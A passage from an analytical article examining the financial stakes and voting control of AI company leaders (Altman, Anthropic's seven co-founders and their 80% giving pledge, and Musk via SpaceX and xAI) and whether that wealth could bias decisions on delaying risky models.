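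Even Altman's energy stakes probably have little effect on a judgement about whether a particular model crosses a safety threshold. Helion's first plant is not due to supply electricity before 2028, and delaying a release by a month would hardly change how much power the world needs in the 2030s. These investments are more likely to bias his choice of suppliers, and perhaps his views on whether governments should limit the growth of AI.

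Altman's borrowing could make him more sensitive to short-term setbacks. Jin and Clark reported that he has pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line, which he uses to invest in other companies. Lenders can often demand repayment or more collateral when pledged shares lose value, so a slump in AI valuations might hurt him quickly, though the terms of his loan are not public.

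Altman's beliefs may also have come before his investments. He backed Helion seven years before ChatGPT came out, perhaps because he already expected the world to need far more energy. If so, selling his shares would remove the conflict of interest without changing his mind about how fast AI should grow.

Power and standing may matter more to Altman than any of these holdings. In the October 2026 interview, he said that power "would be closer to true" as a motive than money. He also said, as Dina reported, that he used to be very motivated by money but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. He wanted to leave a mark. That aim gives him a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin his reputation, but also a reason to keep OpenAI ahead of its rivals, who could overtake it if a single model were delayed. Recusal can keep him out of decisions about a contract with Helion, but it can't remove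 his desire to win.

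## How much of Anthropic do its co-founders own?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owned about 1.4% of the company when it filed to go public, and each of the six other founders owned almost exactly as much. These are small percentages for founders, but Amodei's shares were worth nearly $29 billion in early December 2026. His stake is far better documented than Altman's because Anthropic has published a prospectus, which it filed on 26 October and amended in November. The company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

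### Seven nearly equal stakes

The seven founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in January 2021. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the prospectus's figures for their beneficial ownership as of 30 September. The values below use the share price of 3 December.

| Founder | Role | Shares | Value at $119.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 million | $29.2 billion |
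| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 million | $29.1 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 million | $29.0 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 million | $29.0 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | 241.4 million | $28.9 billion |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 million | $28.8 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 million | $27.7 billion |

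The seven co-founders together held about 1.69 billion shares. Anthropic did not state its total number of shares, but Lichtenberg worked it out from the 846.8 million shares the company had put into a new public benefit fund. Anthropic said these made up 5% of its fully diluted shares at the end of June, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion. On that basis, Amodei held 1.42% and the seven together held 10%.

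The listing then diluted them a little. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock in a simultaneous private sale. If they also paid $83 a share, Anthropic issued about 1.4 billion new shares, and Amodei's stake is now about 1.3%.

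### What the count includes and omits

Each founder's total includes about 2.2 million options and 0.6 million restricted stock units that vest within 60 days, but no awards that vest later. The ownership table doesn't give the exercise price of the options, so the values above are too high by less than 1%. Daniela Amodei's total also includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her spouse.

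Dario Amodei would rank first in the table instead of sixth if he had not given some shares away. Anthropic lists him with 245 million shares, but 4.6 million of those are in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. He no longer owns the donated shares, but he can recommend grants from the funds and can still vote the shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies through which charitable shareholders gave Amodei their votes. The donated shares therefore add to his influence but not to his wealth. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and the table's totals include any pledged shares they have not yet donated.

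The largest gap concerns Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom the company describes as "often referred to as a co-founder". *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that he does not belong to the group through which the other seven vote. He is also missing from the ownership table, so the size of his stake is unknown. If it matched the others', it would be worth about $29 billion, but it could be much smaller.

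### From a private price to a public one

Investors paid $589.01 a share in Anthropic's last private funding round, in May and June 2026. The company split each ordinary share into ten in September, so that price is equivalent to $58.90 now. The price may overstate what the founders' shares were worth at the time, because the investors received preferred stock, which has rights that ordinary shares lack.

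On 10 November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). It eventually sold more shares, at $83 each. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price fell to $97.17 by the end of the day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). It dropped below the listing price the following week, then recovered quickly (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

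| Date | Price per share | Amodei's 240.6 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2026, private round | $58.90 | $14.2 billion |
| Listing price | $83.00 | $20.0 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $26.8 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $23.4 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $21.4 billion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $17.8 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $25.6 billion |
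| 3 December | $119.68 | $28.8 billion |

The table assumes that Amodei has sold no shares. The last price, $119.68, comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which calls it a closing price. It was probably a midday price, because the article appeared at about 1 p.m. New York time, three hours before trading ended.

Dario Amodei's stake gained about $11 billion in the last ten days or so of this period. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that Anthropic paid him nearly $18 million for all of 2025, mostly in stock and option awards, and paid Daniela Amodei $16.4 million. An eight-cent change in the share price now changes Dario Amodei's wealth by more than a year's pay, so nearly all of his financial incentives come from the stake he already holds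 rather than his salary and annual awards.

### What the founders could sell

The October prospectus named all seven founders as sellers in the listing but left blank the number of shares they would sell. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion in total from the listing, Zinner found, which equals about 24 million shares at $83 each. Even if the founders were the only sellers and sold equal amounts, each would have sold about 3.4 million shares for almost $290 million and kept more than 98% of their stake.

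Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after a listing in which they cannot sell. Anthropic's November amendment lists dates on which more of the restricted shares may become available for resale. A founder who has to wait for one of these dates holds shares whose value changes daily but cannot yet sell them.

### Why the percentages are small

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each own a much larger share of the companies they run than Amodei owns of Anthropic. One reason is that Anthropic's founders split their ownership into seven nearly equal stakes. If Amodei had held all seven, he would have owned about 10% of the company before the listing.

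The other reason is dilution. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed and has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure. It raised much of its money by issuing investors shares or notes that later became shares. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, each roughly ten times any one founder's stake.

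Repeated dilution quickly shrinks even a very large stake. Suppose seven founders own all of a company's shares, and the company then issues new shares ten times, increasing the total by a quarter each time. Each issue leaves the founders with 80% of their previous percentage, so they end up with about 11%, or 1.5% each. Anthropic's share issues varied in size, but they left its founders with similar percentages.

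The sums are still very large because Anthropic's value grew far faster than its number of shares. Greg Brockman owns roughly 3.5% of OpenAI, more than twice the percentage of Anthropic that Amodei owns. But because Anthropic has a higher valuation, Amodei's stake is worth about two thirds as much as Brockman's $44 billion.

### One share with half the votes

If every share had one vote, the founders would be a small minority. Until this year they had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and in September the company asked its shareholders to approve a new arrangement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

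| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, public investors and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
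| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Class F is a single share that keeps 50.1% of the vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, so any four of them can control that 50.1%, as Wise noted. Four founders who together hold about 5% of Anthropic's value could therefore outvote all the other shareholders. Amodei would need three of the other founders to agree with him. If no majority forms, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

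Founders lose their say over the Class F share if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days. Lichtenberg reported that a founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep a say, so the minimum is apparently about 2%. For Amodei that would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $576 million in early December. Wanting to stay in control is a reason not to sell at companies where founders' votes depend on the shares they own, but Anthropic's founders can part with almost all their stock and keep their influence.

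This protects the founders from investors who want faster growth. Anthropic warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, and a company would need to be able to make such decisions to delay a profitable but dangerous model. But public shareholders also could not vote the founders out if the founders' own wealth had biased their judgement.

### Who can overrule whom

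The general vote elects three of the seven directors. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those seats, and Anthropic had not yet named the third director in September. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four and can remove them. So although the founders can win any ordinary shareholder vote, they cannot choose most of the board. The trust's four directors are a majority and could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive against the wishes of all seven founders, though the founders could still keep him on the board.

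Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", which makes them the main check on people with $29 billion stakes. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the listing. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of the four trustees became known for work on AI safety.

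According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company mainly through the directors they choose. Two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the trust can do this only when a decision is justified largely on the grounds that rivals create the risks anyway.

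The trustees appoint new trustees for renewable one-year terms, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so she has a chance to object to a new trustee before the appointment, but she can't veto it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally requires members of nominating committees to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

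Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' share of that power presumably comes from their Class E shares, which Rijo found they lose if they join a competitor. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and guessed that any such rule must be in the trust's own agreement, which was secret until Anthropic published it with its October filing. An override would need much wider support than four founders' votes. But many employees also own Anthropic shares, so most of the people who could overrule the disinterested trustees would have money at stake.

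The trust can also weaken its own position by leaving a board seat empty. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors on each side, so the board could split evenly. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. For a vote on delaying a model, someone would first have had to decide whether Amodei's shares counted as a conflict.

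## Do the Anthropic founders' pledges remove the incentive?

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes. If they do, each will personally gain only a fifth as much from a rise in the share price. But they can change their minds, they have set no deadline, and they still own almost all of the shares. Even a founder who intends to give the money away has a reason to want the share price to rise, because there would be more to give.

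### What the founders promised

Amodei made the pledge public in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI. He wrote, "All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth," but did not say by when or to whom.

Amodei presented the pledge as a response to inequality. He thinks AI could create personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars, and that wealthy people have an obligation to help those who lose out. He did not present the pledge as a safeguard for decisions about dangerous models, and one made for that purpose would probably have been designed differently.

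Anthropic's October prospectus repeats the promise but applies it to 80% of each founder's "personal equity in Anthropic", according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The two versions probably cover about the same amount today. They could differ later, because a founder who sold shares and bought property would owe 80% of the property's value under the essay's wording, but perhaps not under the prospectus's.

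The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, which could be working charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds.

### Promised shares, donated shares and the company's fund

The pledge is separate from the 4.6 million shares Dario Amodei has already moved into donor-advised funds and the 846.8 million shares Anthropic has put into its Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

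| | Founders' pledge | Amodei's donor-advised funds | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 1.35 billion | 4.6 million | 846.8 million |
| Value at the $83 listing price | $112 billion | $382 million | $70 billion |
| Legal owner | The founders | The charities that run the accounts | A company that Anthropic owns |
| Who chooses the recipients | Each founder | The charities, on Amodei's advice | Anthropic, under rules it has yet to publish |
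| Can the founder take the shares back? | Yes, until they give them away | No | They were never the founder's |

A donor-advised fund lets a donor give shares to the charity that runs the fund and recommend grants later. The charity can sell or keep the shares, and it nearly always approves the recommended grants. The law sets no minimum annual payout for each fund, so the money can stay there for a long time.

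The main tax advantage of giving shares away is avoiding capital gains tax. Founders got their shares for almost nothing, so nearly the whole price counts as a gain when they sell. At the top US federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on $1 billion of shares is about $238 million. If the founder gives the shares to a donor-advised fund instead, nobody pays that tax, so the gift costs the founder at most about $762 million in spendable money. The founder can also deduct the gift, but only up to 30% of income each year, and can carry the rest forward for five more years. Because of these limits, the deduction helps little when the gift is many times the founder's annual income.

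The Public Benefit Fund is a gift from the company, so all shareholders bear the cost. A founder with about 1.4% of Anthropic bears about $1 billion of it at the listing price. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose a wholly owned company over a charity to have more freedom in how it gives. The fund could donate large sums to non-profits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic would not normally get a tax deduction for moving shares into a company it owns until the fund gave something to a charity.

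The fund can also grow faster than the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the company is worth $1 trillion at the baseline and the fund holds 5%, the fund is worth $50 billion. If the company's value then rises to $1.5 trillion and the board approves the addition, the fund holds 7%, worth $105 billion, which is more than double its earlier value. Anyone at Anthropic who cares about what the fund could do therefore has a stronger reason to want growth than an ordinary shareholder.

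### How much has been given

Amodei's 4.6 million donated shares are about 2% of what he would have to give to fulfil the pledge. The ownership table lists these shares only because he still votes them, so he may have given away others that it does not show. The other founders may also have given shares away, but their gifts so far are not public.

The founders may have to wait to make large gifts. According to Canelakes, their lock-up lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It could end earlier, after the results for the third quarter of 2027, and some shares may become available after about 180 days. The founders will probably make several decisions about new models before then, while holding nearly their full stakes.

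Anthropic's staff have their own donation scheme, and about half of them take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. Amodei put the staff's pledges at "billions" in January, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). How much has reached working charities is not public.

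The company has also given some cash. In November it pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for non-profits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes.

### What a founder would keep

At the listing price of $83, Dario Amodei's stake was worth $20.0 billion. Giving away 80% of it would leave him with $4.0 billion, more than Sam Altman's entire estimated fortune. At the 3 December price, the remaining 20% would be worth $5.8 billion. So even if he had already set aside every pledged share, about two weeks of trading would have made him $1.8 billion richer.

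A pledge to give away a percentage of one's wealth leaves part of the incentive in place. A founder who gives away 80% keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar, however high the share price goes. A promise to give away everything above a fixed sum, say $1 billion, would leave the founder with no private gain from growth beyond that sum.

The pledge also does not reduce the founders' power. They keep their say over Anthropic's controlling votes even after giving away 80% of their wealth, although Amodei wrote in his essay that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

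### More money to give is also a motive

If a safety delay takes 5% off the share price, a founder with $20 billion in shares loses $1 billion. If that founder always meant to give away 80%, only $200 million of the loss is personal, and someone with $4 billion left would hardly notice it in daily life. This is the best argument that the pledge helps. The pledge is also some evidence about the founders' motives, because people who wanted money above everything else would be less likely to make it.

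But the causes the founder cares about lose the other $800 million. The best global health charities can save a life for something like $5,000, so $800 million would save 160,000 lives at that rate, although the cost per life would surely rise with so much to spend. People run out of good uses for private spending fairly quickly, while a millionth malaria net protects a child about as well as the first. A sincere giver may therefore want the next billion more than a selfish person would.

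A sincere giver would also care more about the victims of an AI disaster, which is a reason for caution. But the danger is harder to measure than the donations. Counting only expected lives, saving 160,000 people would justify a 16% chance of killing a million. Few people would accept that trade if it were stated plainly, but a founder who underestimated the danger could feel generous while unknowingly making it.

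The calculation also treats the money as lost, though much of it may move elsewhere. If Anthropic holds back a model and customers go to a competitor, the competitor's owners gain some of what Anthropic's shareholders lose, and they might give some of it away too. A founder who cared only about total charitable giving would subtract those gifts from the loss. But people tend to value money more when they control it, partly because they trust their own judgement of how to use it.

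Anthropic's leaders apparently recognize that owning shares can conflict with the mission, at least for staff. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. Someone who had pledged 80% of their shares to charity would also have a reason to be unhappy, because the charity would receive nothing of value.

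The pledges' effect on the incentive depends partly on how soon the donated shares are sold. If a charity sells them at once, it loses no money when the price later falls, and the founder needn't worry about the price on its behalf. If the founder waits to donate, both still have an interest in the price. Before the listing, many of Anthropic's staff seemed to think the company was worth more than its valuation, and would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A donor who expects the price to double may think it more generous to wait.

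### Charities that depend on the share price

Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. Its supporters fund global health, animal welfare and AI safety research. Anthropic plans to keep most of its safety research in-house, so outside safety groups will probably depend more on donations from individual founders and staff than on the Public Benefit Fund.

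A non-profit in that position can lose income suddenly if Anthropic's share price falls, and the price ranged from about $74 to $120 in the first two weeks of trading. Its independence may also suffer. If it tests Anthropic's models or campaigns for stricter AI laws, this work could reduce the value of the donations it depends on. Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. But a reviewer who owns no Anthropic stock might still lose their job if their employer relies on gifts of the stock and its price collapses.

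Many of the likely recipients have been through something similar with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's leading funders and later went to prison for fraud. Transformer reported that organisations in line for Anthropic money remember the collapse. Nothing suggests that Anthropic is a fraud, but a charity can also lose its funding when a donor's wealth collapses without any fraud.

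Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and expects medium-sized donors to play an outsize role. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so it could produce thousands of such donors. Having many donors protects a charity if one of them dislikes its work, but protects it much less if the share price falls, because they all hold the same stock. A charity can protect gifts it has already received by selling the shares immediately, but the next year's gifts will still depend on the price.

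Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic and major funders of AI safety work, went further than the founders. Their spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This addresses private gain more fully than a revocable pledge, because the couple no longer own the shares. But if the non-profit has kept the shares, the amount it can give still depends on Anthropic's value.

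### Do billionaires keep such promises?

The closest comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. By mid-2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, according to Capital Research Center's *A report on the Giving Pledge*.

The most useful study of the Giving Pledge's results comes from the Institute for Policy Studies, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as a progressive think tank. It examined the 57 original US signatories after 15 years. Fortune (2026) reported that only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half of their wealth. Thirty-two of the 57 were still billionaires, and their wealth had grown by 283% since they signed, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *New Report “Giving Pledge at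 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative*. After that much growth, half of a fortune is nearly twice the original whole, so a signatory can give away billions and still fall further behind on the pledge. Most of the donations went to private foundations and donor-advised funds, not directly to working charities.

The study is weaker evidence of broken promises than it seems. The Giving Pledge allows people to give when they die, so living signatories can still keep it. Signing is also a poor guide to how much someone gives. George Soros never signed and has given away 76% of his fortune, while Buffett, who helped create the pledge, has given away 30%, or more than $60 billion.

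There are reasons to expect more of Anthropic's founders. In 2010, Amodei was already writing about his own donations on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. As doctoral students, he and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which causes do the most good. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that the sense of peril and promise around AI should make its donors act more urgently. But he finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

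For safety decisions, though, the timing of the gift matters as much as whether it happens. A founder who leaves 80% of their shares to charity in a will fulfills the pledge but still holds the whole stake during every decision they make at the company.

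## How much of xAI does Elon Musk own?

Elon Musk owns xAI only through his shares in SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company he runs, which bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026. He owns between 36% and 48% of SpaceX, depending on which shares one counts, and controls more than 80% of its votes. His stake and his voting share are both far larger than those of any single founder at OpenAI or Anthropic.

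### From X to xAI to SpaceX

In March 2025, xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Musk controlled both companies in each deal, and SpaceX accounts for both mergers as deals "between entities under common control" in its amended prospectus of 3 June 2026.

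The price set for xAI in the merger could still have affected Musk's stake in the combined company. If he had owned 40% of both xAI and SpaceX, he would have ended up with 40% of the combined company at any price. But if he owned a larger percentage of xAI than of SpaceX, a high price for xAI would have benefited him at the expense of SpaceX's other shareholders. Published estimates of his xAI stake predate the merger, so they do not describe his current holdings.

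SpaceX sold shares to the public at $135 each and began trading on 12 June. It raised $85.7 billion and was soon worth more than $2 trillion, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). The shares then fell by nearly a third before the end of July and recovered part of the loss in August. *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the company was worth about $1.79 trillion on 4 December. That is close to the $1.77 trillion implied by the listing price.

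### 36%, 41% or 48.4%?

The 48.4% figure comes from a filing that Musk made in August. It covers 6.42 billion shares of three kinds, which the June prospectus also lists:

| | Shares | Value at the $135 listing price | Does Musk own them yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held through his trusts | 4.77 billion | $643 billion | Yes |
| Stock options | 350 million | $44 billion | No, but he can buy them at any time for $8.40 each |
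| Restricted shares | 1.30 billion | $176 billion | Only if SpaceX meets certain targets |

The restricted shares are performance awards that SpaceX has already issued in Musk's name, but he loses them if the company misses the targets. The regulator's rules count them as beneficially owned because he can vote them. *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that when news outlets valued the whole 48.4% at about $907 billion, Musk objected that some of the shares were still subject to vesting. At the same share price, his stake is worth about $720 billion without the restricted shares and after subtracting the cost of exercising his options.

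The percentages differ because people make different choices about the options and the restricted shares, both in Musk's holding and in the company's total. These are the results for the share count in the June prospectus:

| What the count includes | Musk's shares | All SpaceX shares | Musk's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares he owns now, out of all issued shares | 4.77 billion | 13.09 billion | 36.4% |
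| The same, with restricted shares left out of the total too | 4.77 billion | 11.79 billion | 40.4% |
| The same, plus his options | 5.12 billion | 12.14 billion | 42.1% |
| Everything, including restricted shares | 6.42 billion | 13.44 billion | 47.8% |

The figure in the last row is slightly lower than the 48.4% in Musk's August filing, presumably because the filing used a different total. The other widely reported figure, about 41%, falls between those in the second and third rows, so it apparently excludes all the restricted shares.

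The 41% figure is probably the best of these for judging Musk's financial interest. He may well never receive the restricted shares, because their targets are so remote. If he doesn't, no one else will own them either, and his other shares will make up a larger part of what remains. The 36.4% figure is calculated as if another investor owned the restricted shares.

Musk's salary hardly matters compared with his shares. SpaceX has paid him $54,080 a year since 2019. A one-cent change in the share price changes the value of his shares by about $48 million, or roughly 880 years of that salary.

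### Only Musk can dismiss Musk

SpaceX has two main classes of stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and Musk owns nearly all of them. Immediately after the listing he held 82.4% of the votes, or 84.4% if he exercised his options.

Musk can already vote restricted shares that he has not yet earned, and they carry about a fifth of all the votes at SpaceX. He would have a majority even if those shares did not exist, with about 78% of the votes, but they leave him room to issue new stock. SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion, and paying in stock reduced Musk's portion of the votes by less than one percentage point, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026).

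SpaceX's Class B shareholders elect just over half of its directors by themselves, and Musk has about 93% of the Class B votes. Under the company's charter, removing him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board also takes a majority of those votes, so the directors cannot remove him if he rejects their advice that a model is too dangerous to release. At Anthropic, by contrast, a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial interest elects most of the board, and OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Altman, though he returned five days later.

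Some of them also have large interests in AI growth. Antonio Gracias sits on the board and its executive pay committee. He runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI's subsidiaries under three agreements worth a total of $20.2 billion. The June prospectus lists two other members of the pay committee as independent, but not Gracias. Like Anthropic, SpaceX is exempt from Nasdaq's independence rules as a controlled company.

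Before the listing, Musk agreed not to sell any of his SpaceX shares until 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Even then, selling would reduce his voting power, because a Class B share has ten votes and generally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its owner sells it. Musk therefore has to keep his wealth in SpaceX shares to keep all of his votes, although he could sell a great many before losing his majority. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, can give away almost all of their stock and keep their say in the company.

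Musk is under little pressure to sell. The prospectus lists only 237,530 of his SpaceX shares, worth about $32 million at the listing price, as security for personal loans.

### A Mars colony and computers in orbit

Musk's restricted shares come from two awards. The board granted the first, of one billion shares, in January 2026. It has 15 equal instalments, each with a target for SpaceX's market value. The targets rise from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion. No instalment vests until SpaceX has also established a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants.

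The second award began in November 2025, when xAI promised Musk shares for reaching a series of valuation targets. SpaceX took over the promise with the merger. Musk had already met the first target and received 25.2 million SpaceX shares for it. In March 2026, SpaceX replaced those shares and the rest of the award with about 302 million restricted shares. These vest in 12 instalments as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, but only once the company has built data centres beyond Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year".

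In this exchange Musk gave up shares worth $3.4 billion at the listing price and accepted a much harder condition. In return he received Class B shares instead of Class A and could vote all 302 million immediately, which gave him about 5% of the company's votes.

Neither award is likely to pay him soon. SpaceX is already worth enough to meet the first three market-value targets of the Mars award and the first two of the other, but it has no colony and no data centres on the required scale. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in mid-2026, according to SiliconANGLE. If the computing target refers to capacity in operation, it is about 71,000 times that amount. The target is also nearly thirty times the world's average electricity output.

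The two awards encourage somewhat different things. The market-value targets reward growth from any source. The Mars condition rewards progress with rockets and spacecraft, and AI matters there mainly as a source of funding. The computing condition is most closely tied to AI, because almost nobody would need that much computing for anything else. A legal limit on computing power could permanently prevent Musk from earning the second award.

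SpaceX describes no safety condition for either award. Musk would not lose an instalment because a model caused serious harm, unless the harm lowered the company's market value or led to him losing his job. SpaceX already ties some pay to something other than its valuation: some of its finance chief's options vest only if the cost of launching a ton into orbit falls by 50%, 80% and 90%. It could have set a similar condition for AI incidents. But SpaceX's board certifies whether Musk has met his targets, and a safety condition would do little if only directors he can replace checked it.

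The awards also matter less than their size suggests. If SpaceX reached a value of $7.5 trillion without issuing more shares, each share would be worth about $573. The shares Musk already owns would then be worth $2.7 trillion, and all the restricted shares about $750 billion. His existing stake, which does not depend on a colony on Mars, therefore rewards him much more for growth than the awards do.

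### Tesla's award and the failed merger

Musk also runs Tesla, the carmaker, and owned a little under 20% of it in June. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a new performance award that could give him up to about 424 million more shares in 12 instalments, the first when the company's market value reaches $2 trillion and the last at $8.5 trillion. Each instalment also requires a business result, such as a level of profit, 20 million cars delivered, a million humanoid robots or a million driverless taxis in service. The robots and taxis depend on AI, so this award too pays Musk for getting AI into wide use. The product targets are numbers of units and subscriptions, and they do not take accidents into account.

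Tesla also invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before the merger with SpaceX, and in May 2026 it held about 19 million SpaceX shares, worth $2.6 billion at the listing price. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and another $303 million in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries for its data centres.

Tesla and SpaceX discussed a full merger in the autumn of 2026, and each set up a special board committee to negotiate. Musk said in October that he thought a merger was "a good idea", but that he could not take part in the talks because he had a conflict of interest. On 7 December both companies announced that the talks had ended because they could not agree on a price and other terms. Investors had reportedly expected Tesla's shareholders to ask for about 20% more than the market price, according to Landymore (2026), in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla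 and SpaceX*. Berkowitz cautioned that the announcement might be a negotiating move, since Musk controls both companies.

The first of Musk's two personal reasons to want the deal was control. In early 2024 he said he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes to lead it into AI and robotics. If SpaceX had bought Tesla with new Class A shares at the market values of 4 December plus 20%, he would have held more than 70% of the votes in the combined company.

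The second was the Tesla award. 金融界 explains that if another company buys Tesla, some of the award's business targets count as met, and the purchase price determines how many market-value targets Musk has met. Tesla was worth $1.62 trillion on 4 December, so an offer at a 20% premium would have valued it at $1.94 trillion, just under the first market-value target. A slightly higher offer could have earned him an instalment of about 35 million shares even if Tesla had made no more cars or robots.

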